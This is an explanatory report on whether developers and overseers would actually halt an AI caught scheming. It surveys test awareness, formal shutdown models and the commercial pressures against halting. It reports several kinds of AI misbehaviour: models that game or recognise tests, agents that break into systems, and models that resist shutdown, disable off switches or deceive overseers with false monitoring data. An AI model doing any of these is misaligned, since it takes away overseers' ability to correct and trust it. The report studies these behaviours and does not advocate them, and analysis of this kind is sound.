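# Would people switch off an AI caught scheming?

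## What the question is and what counts as switching an AI off

"We could just switch it off" is a common reply to the worry that an AI system might one day work against the people who run it. It assumes that people would find out what the system was doing, that they would be able to stop it, and that they would choose to. This report is about the last of these assumptions. "Willingness" here means the readiness of people with the power to halt an AI to do so when the evidence calls for it.

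The other two claims have had plenty of attention. Dahlgren's blog post on the reply, *Just switch it off*, begins by arguing that users must first realise a model is dangerous, and that a model that expects to be replaced for misbehaving has a reason to look safe during training. Research on corrigibility, an AI's tendency to accept and help with correction by its overseers, is about whether the system would let people stop it. Government rules also tend to concern ability. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, quote US defence guidelines under which an AI system must be "governable", meaning that the agency using it can "disengage or deactivate" it when it shows unintended behaviour. An agency could meet that standard and still choose to leave the system running.

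Being able to switch an AI off may be the easier part, at least on a small scale. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", though he thought a global one almost impossible. He added that even where a switch is easy to build, the competitive and operational costs of a shutdown discourage its use. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, said in the same article that the people operating the switch may have to decide before they have all the information.

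### Misalignment, scheming and reward hacking

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers or users did not intend. Scheming is misalignment in which the AI deliberately hides its aims from the people overseeing it so that it can advance them later. Reward hacking, which is getting a high score on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend, can be mistaken for scheming.

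A test question in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) illustrates reward hacking. A student asks for help with a research paper and says the help will be judged by the number of relevant references. An AI that recommends adding references regardless of relevance raises the count without improving the paper. Suppose instead that the AI has acquired the aim of promoting one company's research, and openly puts that company's reports into every reading list. This AI is misaligned but not scheming. It would be scheming if it added the reports only when it judged that nobody would check, and gave unbiased lists when it suspected a review, so that it could keep the job and go on promoting the company.

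In every version, the student finds a reference that does not belong and cannot tell from the reference alone why it is there. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the search for language in apes, breaks the charge of scheming into parts: the AI has goals that diverge from what people want, it tends to pursue them on its own, and it hides them because it knows they diverge. A log of actions is decent evidence about tendencies, but someone has to infer what the system knew and whether it hid something on purpose. Even deliberate concealment does not prove scheming, since a reward hacker also has a reason to hide a trick that would stop scoring once the graders noticed it.

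Specialists define scheming differently. Pistillo and Stix, of the safety lab Apollo Research, include reward hacking among the scheming strategies that agencies should test for, along with sabotage and intentional lying. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, uses "scheming" only for covert misalignment and the looser term "scheming-related" for open misalignment. Some real behaviour is hard to classify. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals", and that readings of the model's internal activity indicate that it is aware of crossing a line as it does so. This is misalignment, but it is hard to say whether it is also scheming, because the model was serving the user's goal.

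Explanations of an AI's motive can also change after the incident. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies halt dangerous systems, records that the first explanation of why OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was replaced the following month. Anyone deciding on a halt in the first week had only the first explanation.

### When a model recognises the test

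Much of the evidence on misalignment comes from tests in which a developer or outside evaluator puts a model in a staged situation and watches what it does. This evidence is weaker if the model can tell that the situation is staged.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of both and measured how often each model rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and each closed-source developer's newest model outscored its older ones.

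Models do not always say when they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute of two successive Anthropic models. Asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but unprompted remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only the remarks would have thought that test recognition was falling. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

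Vishwarupe and colleagues use invented numbers to show how a safety claim can fail when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model schemes in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims that the rate in real use is no higher than 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 5 + 20 = 25%, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test. Running more tests and averaging the results does not help. Over an even mix of tests and real use, a model that behaves well in every test and badly everywhere else scores one half, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both settings. Telling them apart requires comparing the two settings, and some tasks, such as a specially built attack scenario, have no real-world counterpart.

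It is less clear how much recognising a test changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of AI models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. The two groups may differ in other ways, and the researchers saw no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode the model suspected a simulation, considered that refusing might be the right answer, decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, is better evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. Covert behaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being in a test.

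The opposite error is also possible. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences. So a clean result may come from a model that behaves well only because it is being watched, and an alarming one from a model that treated the scenario as unreal. Someone reluctant to order a halt can cite either possibility as a reason to wait for better evidence.

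### Kinds of halt

A halt is any deliberate human act that stops an AI system or its development, and a pause is a halt meant from the start to be temporary. The effect of a halt depends largely on what happens to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run the model again. The table lists the main kinds of halt, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

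| Halt | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | One conversation, or one agent's task | Every other running copy of the model |
| Stopping a run | A whole job, such as a test with many copies or a stretch of training | The model, and other work with it |
| Suspending internal deployment | The developer's own use of the model inside the company, often before any public release | The weights, within easy reach of staff |
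| Locking away the weights of an unreleased model | All use of the model, research included, without special permission | The files, so the company can reverse the step |
| Withdrawing a public model | Use by the people who already rely on it | The weights, and often internal use |
| Halting training of successors | Work on the next models | All existing models |
| Deleting all copies | The model, permanently | The knowledge needed to train a similar one |

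Ending a session loses minutes of work. Stopping a run wastes some of the computing already spent on it, and suspending internal deployment slows the company's own engineers. Withdrawing the model from customers loses revenue and breaks whatever they have built on it. Halting work on successors gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, and deletion destroys an expensive asset along with the evidence of what went wrong. These steps run from least to most damaging for the company, but the order can change. A company whose engineers do most of their work through an internal model might lose less by withdrawing a public model that few people use than by suspending the internal one.

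"They shut it down" can mean several things. Dahlgren takes switching off to mean deleting the weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers much milder steps. Its sponsor still hoped in late November to get the bill through the outgoing Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to do four things: stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the technology down. It also mentions gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving its work to an earlier version. A developer under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights, so it could fully obey an order to shut down and still have everything it needs to start the model again the next week.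 The rule makes sense because investigators would want the weights.

### From noticing to stopping

Every halt depends on several people. Someone has to notice the behaviour and report it. The report has to reach a person with the authority to halt the model, who has to decide to do it. Staff then have to carry out the order everywhere the model is running.

For this reason, Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice and that the red button is a misleading picture of it. He names four things the practice must establish: what people can technically interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The last is easy to overlook. If a company listens only to its senior researchers, a contractor who sees something wrong in the logs may report it to no effect.

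Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links independently holds 80% of the time. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the decision-maker were certain to be willing and the other four links stayed at 80%, the chance would rise only to 41%. For a halt to go through 90% of the time, each link would have to hold about 98% of the time.

Real links are unlikely to be independent. If five links each hold 80% of the time, a halt follows in 80% of cases when they all fail on the same occasions, and in none when no two fail on the same occasion. A capable system would need to break only one link to prevent a halt. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that it could do this by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false monitoring data.

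Colgan and colleagues also show how hard it would be to switch an AI off everywhere. Their study of US shutdown powers describes increasingly drastic responses, from monitoring, to revoking an agent's credentials, to shutting down the model, to cutting a data centre off from the electricity grid. An agent may hold credentials that no human knows about. Copies may be running on machines that the developer does not control, and backup power can keep a data centre running after it is cut off from the grid.

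They give four reasons why the earlier steps might fail and leave cutting the power as the only option: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has compromised the system, or people cannot agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. From outside, a company that cannot agree in time looks much like one that does not want to act. If a model stays in use after a bad incident, that is therefore only weak evidence of unwillingness until it is clear why the earlier steps failed. But willingness also matters before anyone has to decide. An engineer who expects managers to do nothing has less reason to file a report, and a company that fears what it might find can look less hard for the problem.

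### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether people would choose to halt an AI, and each has limits. Formal models of shutdown can show which conclusions depend on assuming that the person at the switch is ready to press it. Economic arguments can show what a developer stands to lose by halting and gain by waiting, but not how a particular company will weigh the two. Experiments can isolate single causes of reluctance, though usually with little at stake. The cases from 2026 in which developers did or did not halt show how they acted when they had products, customers and rivals to consider, but there are few such cases. Incident records can show how often anyone stops a harmful system, and who does it. The experience of other hazardous industries can show which rules and habits get people to stop costly operations on uncertain evidence. Polls, staff statements and scenario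 exercises show what people say they would do before they have to face the consequences of doing it.

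## Formal models of AI shutdown and what they assume about people

Every formal model of AI shutdown includes a person with a switch and an assumption about when that person will press it. That assumption affects how much protection the switch gives and, in some models, whether the AI has any reason to leave the switch working.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum conditions for calling an AI corrigible:

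1. The AI tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

All four are conditions on the AI. It could meet all of them while its programmers overlooked a serious fault, or saw it and did nothing.

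Soares and colleagues argue that a highly capable AI would not be corrigible by default. An agent that always chooses whatever it expects to best achieve its goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can achieve more of almost any goal while it is running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Learning that its programmers meant to give it a different goal does not change this, because the agent judges the correction by the goal it already has. Penalizing deception does not help much either, because an agent that gains by misleading its programmers has a reason to look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover.

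In one simple model, an agent acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. It scores points for its ordinary task if the button stays unpressed, and for shutting down if they press it. If shutting down earns too little, the agent will give up some points to keep them from pressing the button. If it earns too much, the agent will give up points to make them press it, possibly by doing harm on purpose.

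An obvious fix, known as utility indifference, is to compensate the agent on shutdown for the utility it would otherwise have received. The agent then shuts down on command, but it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines it builds obey the button too. It also has an incentive to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose it scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent values each plan by its expected score when the button stays unpressed. Watching the coin is therefore worth 5, but building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads.

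This model represents the programmers only as a probability of pressing the button, which the agent's first action can raise or lower. What an uncompensated agent does therefore depends on how willing they are to press it. Suppose the agent's goal is worth 100 if it keeps running and 0 if people shut it down, and disabling the button subtracts 5. If people would press with probability 0.5, leaving the button alone is worth 50 and disabling it is worth 95, so the agent disables it. If they would press with probability 0.02, leaving the button alone is worth 98, so the agent does nothing. The agent is no more corrigible in the second case, because it leaves the button alone only when shutdown is unlikely enough. An AI that leaves its off switch alone therefore gives little evidence of corrigibility if it has reason to think nobody will use the switch.

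### The shutdown problem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) focuses on a narrower property than corrigibility, being "shutdownable", which means shutting down when people want you to. The problem is to design a powerful agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Competence matters because developers might build useful agents that were not shutdownable if the only shutdownable ones were useless.

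Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. One applies to an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. If the agent's preferences and foresight meet six conditions, it will reliably try to prevent people from pressing the button if it would rather keep running, and to cause them to press it if it would rather shut down.

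Another theorem suggests that useful agents will usually care whether someone presses their shutdown button. For example, suppose an agent for discovering facts prefers more facts to fewer and can discover 0 to 5 of them in either a short life or a long one. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are consistent, and if for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, then it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In at least 30 pairs it prefers one life to the other, so it often cares whether someone presses the button.

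The remaining theorem is about patience. If the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 later, then on Thornley's assumptions it would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. A less patient agent would give up less to interfere with the button, but it would also be less useful.

To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, a designer must make it violate at least one of the conditions behind these theorems. The natural candidate is what Thornley calls Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the condition that the agent does not mind, in itself, having tampered with the button. Training might make the agent averse to tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could currently be confident that the aversion was broad or strong enough. An agent that had learned not to block the button might still talk people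 out of pressing it, build a decoy, or enlist another agent to block it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the same condition for a different reason. He is responding to arguments that use the shutdown problem to show that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so he considers only agents whose actions would lead to one. He compares them to his dog, which would rather eat something revolting than leave it, but drops it when told to. In his view, Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He argues that a request changes the agent's beliefs, since people's alarm is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly. Tampering with the button after such a request also means defying people, and an agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent to that.

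Thornley and Thorstad's underlying disagreement is about what an imperfect AI would be like. Thornley starts from the premise that it is hard to make an AI that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that an AI could often fail to do what people want and still care enough to stop after an emphatic warning. He adds that the coffee argument is incomplete, because an agent may have many goals and a catastrophe would set back many of them.

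This reply is most persuasive for an AI that is mostly well disposed and has made a mistake. A scheming AI would take a request to stop mainly as a sign that its overseers had caught it. The reply also depends on people making the request. If overseers speak up whenever they see serious danger, a request is strong evidence of danger and silence is reassuring. If they often keep quiet because a halt is expensive, even an AI that wants to respect their wishes can learn little from their silence.

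Thorstad also objects that some proposed solutions make agents perform worse. One line of work, building on Thornley's, trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives, so that they have nothing to gain by postponing shutdown. In Thorstad's example, a game ends after two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both available coins. The trained agent chooses between the short and long games at random, however many coins the long game offers. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax", and argues that whether they are worth accepting depends on how much agents would resist shutdown without this training.

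### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start with a more cooperative machine. Their robot's only aim is to benefit a particular human, but it is unsure what would benefit her. It is considering one action, which is worth U to her, where U may be positive or negative. The game has two steps:

1. The robot chooses between three moves. It can act at once without consulting the human, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means telling her what it plans to do and waiting.
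2. If the robot has deferred, the human either switches it off, which is worth 0, or lets it go ahead, which is worth U.

Suppose that the human is rational, meaning that she knows U and stops the robot exactly when U is negative. If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of 0 and the average value of U. If it defers, she removes every negative outcome and keeps every positive one, so it can expect the average of max(U, 0). Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is at least as high as the best the robot could expect alone. It is strictly higher whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. Compared with acting at once, the gain from deferring is the expected harm that the human prevents.

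This result requires the robot to be uncertain about U. If it knows U, a perfect human cannot improve on its choice, and a fallible one can only make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But designers should not make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with little idea of what people want is not much use to them.

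The rationality of the human matters just as much. If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 8 − 6 = 2. Deferring to a perfectly rational human has an expected value of 8, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is harmful.

Now let the human stop harmful actions with probability q and good ones with probability r. Deferring is then worth

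8(1 − r) − 6(1 − q).

This is more than 2, the value of acting at once, only when the expected harm she prevents (6q) is greater than the expected benefit she gives up (8r). The table applies the formula to several kinds of overseer.

| Overseer | Chance of stopping a harmful action (q) | Chance of stopping a good action (r) | Value of deferring | Compared with acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
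| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 8 | 6 better |
| Reluctant | 20% | 0% | 3.2 | 1.2 better |
| Never presses | 0% | 0% | 2 | Equal |
| Presses at random | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 worse |
| Overcautious | 100% | 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 worse |

If the human never presses the off switch, the harmful action goes ahead one time in five, just as it would if the robot ignored her. The robot also has no reason to prefer deferring to her, since deferring and ignoring her are both worth 2. The overcautious human prevents all of the harm, but a robot that trusted its own estimates would bypass her. Other people might still want her to keep her veto, because the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are the robot's estimates and could be wrong.

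Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that the human's choice has to depend on the value of the action. They note that if she presses the switch at random, deferring to her is never strictly better than the best the robot can do alone. They also study a human whose mistakes come mostly when little is at stake. She lets an action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value and a larger β means more mistakes. With β set at 10, the human in the illustration would stop about 95% of harmful actions and 27% of good ones, and deferring to her would still be worth about 5.6.

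Reluctance to press the off switch is a different kind of failing because it errs in one direction. A manager who dreads the cost of a halt may be least likely to press when the system is most valuable. Later versions of the game do not describe this person either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the human as either rational or irrational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that the irrational human in that version picks whatever is worst for her, which is hard to believe of anyone. In the illustration, she would allow every harmful action and stop every good one, so deferring to her would be worth −6.

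Benavoli and colleagues model a human with ordinary limits. She reveals her preferences through a series of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better, and chooses at random when she cannot tell the options apart. They confirm that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. They also find that she has no incentive to mislead it, which is plausible while the two share the same aim. The model does not cover an overseer with aims of her own, such as one who recognises the harm but would lose something personally by stopping it.

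### When the AI and the human know different things

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption. They find that an AI can do best by sometimes not consulting the human, even when she is perfectly rational and shares its aim.

In their main example, an AI writes code to delete some files for a user. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI does not know this, but it knows whether the code is of a legacy type, made for version 1.0, or a modern type, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

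| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user cannot tell which type of code she is approving. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. Overall this policy is worth 1. The pair do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running the legacy code is worth 1 on average. When asked about modern code, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which is worth 2.5 on average. The combined policy is worth 1.75, although the AI sometimes runs code she would have stopped.

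If the AI could tell the user everything it had observed, it could always defer to her at no loss. But giving her more information, short of everything, can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, Garber and colleagues compare a user who knows only the first digit of her version number with one who knows the whole number. Knowing the whole number raises the value of the best policy from 1 to 4/3, but under that policy the AI stops asking her about one of the two types of code. The paper also considers a user who draws no conclusions from being asked. Giving this user more information can make the results worse, so an AI that shares her aims may still have an incentive to keep her less informed.

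An overseer's decision not to press the off switch can be reasonable given what she knows, even if the AI has information that shows it to be wrong. An outsider who later learned all the facts might mistake her ignorance for unwillingness to switch the AI off.

Garber and colleagues keep the assumption that asking the human carries no penalty, and note that the main results of the original game depend on it. The assumption matters a good deal when the overseer seldom presses the switch. In the +10 and −30 illustration, if she never stops good actions and stops a share q of harmful ones, deferring is worth 6q more than acting at once. If the delay from asking her reduced the payoff by 1, the robot would defer only if she stopped more than one harmful action in six. If she stopped fewer, a robot whose only goal was to help her would act without asking.

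A person's willingness to use the off switch has the opposite effect on an AI whose aims conflict with hers. The robots in these games defer to the human because her decision helps them benefit her. An AI that does not aim to benefit her has no such reason to defer, and the more willing she is to press the switch, the more the AI gains by disabling it.

### AI that seeks its own shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. People would make it hard for the AI to shut itself down and offer shutdown as a reward for completing useful tasks. They might, for example, lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An AI that cannot hack has to work for access to the button. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, whereas an AI with another goal might use the same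 skill against people. The goal thus acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities, and the shutdown does not depend on anyone's willingness to order it.

Soares and colleagues raise the main objection, that an AI that wants people to press its shutdown button might do harm until they press it. Goldstein and Robinson separate two worries: the manipulation might hurt people, or it might succeed so often that the AI is never useful. They reply that both are design problems, and that the AI's environment should make doing its work an easier route to shutdown than misbehaving. If an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, its developers can turn it off and change the incentives for the next version. For instance, they might respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, cutting the AI's computing power until it is still running but can no longer manipulate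 anyone. For the objection to be decisive, critics would have to show that no adequate design is possible.

The reply is reasonable if the first attempts at manipulation are as mild as disturbing pictures. It is weaker if the first attempt could do serious damage, because people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. The people in charge also face a dilemma, because shutting the AI down promptly rewards its misbehaviour, while holding out gives it a reason to try something worse. A slow shutdown is meant to avoid both problems, but it works only if the AI cannot do much harm before the shutdown takes effect.

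Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the proposal and pays more attention to the people involved. He would place the AI inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any AI with dangerous abilities could break out and reach a shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. He contrasts this with designs that rely on people to switch an AI off, which work only if people judge correctly when to do it and then act on that judgement. "Neither is a given", he writes, since people may be tempted to go on enjoying the AI's benefits.

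Developers face the same temptation after the AI has shut itself down. They could restart it in a stronger inner sandbox each time it escaped, until it became too dangerous for the outer sandbox to hold. Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using his method would never create a dangerous AI, but the proof assumes that they stop building more powerful systems as soon as one shuts itself down. So although a shutdown-seeking AI can turn itself off without human help, it still depends on people to leave it off.

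### Corrigible machines and willing people

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make the human's behaviour part of their definition of safe shutdown. They require three things:

- **Obedience:** the AI shuts down whenever the human asks.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks whenever, on the information she has, she should expect continuing to be worse for her than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting the AI down would not leave her worse off than some neutral baseline.

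Caution is required because an obedient AI could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, leaving even a vigilant human no reason to switch it off. Carey and Everitt prove that when all three requirements (obedience, vigilance and caution) hold, the human can expect to do at least as well as the baseline. The AI has to preserve the human's vigilance, for example by not deceiving her, but whether the requirements hold also depends on the human, so the same AI could meet them with one overseer and not with another.

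Even if an AI is corrigible, people must still be willing to switch it off. A corrigible AI would not hide its faults or talk people out of pressing the button, and it would keep the button working. This makes the overseers' task easier and might make some hesitant people willing. But the AI's obedience has no effect if nobody gives the order, as with the robot that defers to a human who never presses the button.

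A better version of the argument relies on an AI that shuts down whenever it should, without waiting to be asked. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment, and they prove that it too benefits the human if the AI is cautious. It would remove the need for constant supervision, but the AI has to be right about what the human wants. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out her real wishes, and then does the opposite of what she tells it. This chatbot is shutdown-aligned and benefits her until she comes to want an AI that simply obeys her. Knowing that an aligned AI would stop itself is also little comfort when people want to stop an AI because it may not be aligned.

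Willing overseers make corrigibility unimportant only for an AI that cannot prevent its own shutdown. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program whose shutdown depends only on people. Corrigibility still matters for an AI that can disable its switch, copy itself elsewhere or mislead the people watching it, and some current models have already resisted shutdown in experiments. Greater willingness to shut down such an AI may even provoke more resistance.

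A corrigible AI is no safer than the judgement of the people who oversee it, and overseers who are willing to shut an AI down can't do so if it can prevent them. Formal models derive the AI's choice from its goals and beliefs, but mostly take the human's readiness to press the off switch as given. In a company, that readiness depends partly on how much a shutdown would cost and who would pay for it.

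## Why a developer might keep a misaligned AI running

### Revenue, customers and the company's own work

A developer that withdraws a model loses revenue, and its customers may move to a rival. If a customer is a hospital or a power company, a sudden withdrawal could itself cause harm. The developer may also depend on the model for its own work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams no longer hold office hours for researchers who need help, because AI agents now handle much of that work. Investors also have a lot at stake, since Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

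A company that halts a model doesn't necessarily lose all of this. It can often go back to its previous model and lose only the newer model's advantages and the cost of switching. Investors also don't always punish caution. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose about 7% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

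That is weak evidence about how investors would react to a scheming model. The delay applied to a future model that nobody was yet paying for, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Rumours of a research breakthrough that weekend may also have helped the share price. A company that had caught its main product deceiving its staff would have much worse news to announce.

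Still, some companies do make sacrifices for the sake of caution. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company limited its own use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

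### Rivals who would carry on

A company might accept the losses from a halt and still doubt that halting would make anyone safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while less careful ones went on, those with the weakest protections would "set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. Amodei also worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

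A company acting alone may do much less than it proposes for all developers. Anthropic's Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Nolan reports that Anthropic itself will try out 14 days.

In an invented example, four firms run similar models, and each firm adds a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $4 trillion. Each firm adds 0.005 × $4 trillion = $20 billion of expected loss, while halting would cost it $10 billion.

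| Who halts, and whose losses count | Expected loss avoided | Cost of halting | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, counting only the tenth of the loss that it would bear | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| One firm, counting everyone's losses, if no rival takes over its work | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |
| One firm, counting everyone's losses, if rivals take over three quarters of its work at equal risk | $5 billion | $10 billion | −$5 billion |
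| All four firms, counting everyone's losses | $80 billion | $40 billion | +$40 billion |

A firm that counts only its own losses keeps a misaligned AI running because it would bear little of the damage. Even if no rival would take over its work, stopping would be in the firm's financial interest only if it bore more than half of the loss. Liability law could raise its share, but few companies could pay for half of a $4 trillion catastrophe.

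The value of a lone halt depends on how much of the work rivals take over and how risky their models are. If they take over three quarters of it with equally risky models, they add back $15 billion of the $20 billion. If they took over only half, the halt would break even. At three quarters, it would be worthwhile if their models were less than two thirds as risky, which is plausible when the halted model has been caught scheming. If their models were twice as risky, they would add back $30 billion and the halt would make the world more dangerous, which is what Anthropic fears. The calculation also counts the firm's whole $10 billion as a loss to society, although rivals would gain some of that business. If the true cost to society were below $5 billion, a lone halt would be worthwhile even if rivals took over three quarters of the work with equally risky models.

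The benefit of a joint halt depends on these four firms being the whole industry. If a fifth firm picked up the abandoned work, the halt would improve safety much less than the four expected.

Axios describes the choice facing AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone halted. None of the invented firms would gain from a joint halt if each bore a tenth of the loss, whichever firm caused it. The halt would save each firm $8 billion but cost it $10 billion, so they would reject even an agreement they fully trusted. People outside the four firms bear the other 60% of the loss and have no say. The firms would want a joint halt only if each bore more than an eighth of the loss, or if halting together were cheaper because nobody lost customers to a rival. Some of the reluctance that companies attribute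 to competition may therefore arise because other people would bear most of the harm, which an agreement among companies would not change.

The argument about rivals is also mainly about whether a careful developer should stay at the frontier. A developer could suspend a model it had caught scheming and still build the next one. But the choice is harder if its engineers need the suspended model to keep up with rivals.

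### Defence against other AI

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, so defenders have little time to secure critical systems with the best models available. He expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. He thinks it will take powerful AI to stop such agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection.

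Pachocki adds that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness". He believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own "as needed", but doesn't say how it would decide when that is.

He argues for AI that is aligned as well as powerful, so his argument gives little support to running a model known to scheme. A defensive system needs wide access to the networks it protects, and that access would make a scheming model more dangerous. Such a model might still be useful for narrow jobs like finding flaws in software, if people or other systems checked each result. The hardest case is a misaligned model already guarding important systems during an attack, because switching it off would immediately leave them exposed.

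### Studying and repairing the model

Researchers may need a faulty model to learn what went wrong. Pachocki describes deep learning as largely an experimental science and argues that alignment has mostly advanced alongside AI in general. For instance, researchers could not monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, until they had built models that reason this way. Halting all work might therefore also stop the work that would fix the fault. And if the model can recognise tests, its misbehaviour may never reappear in the laboratory.

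Most of this research requires the model's weights and a secure computer, and can be done without customers using the model. A developer can withdraw the model, keep a copy for its researchers, and study the records of what it did while in use. The need for research is therefore a poor reason to keep running the model for customers, though it is a good reason not to delete it.

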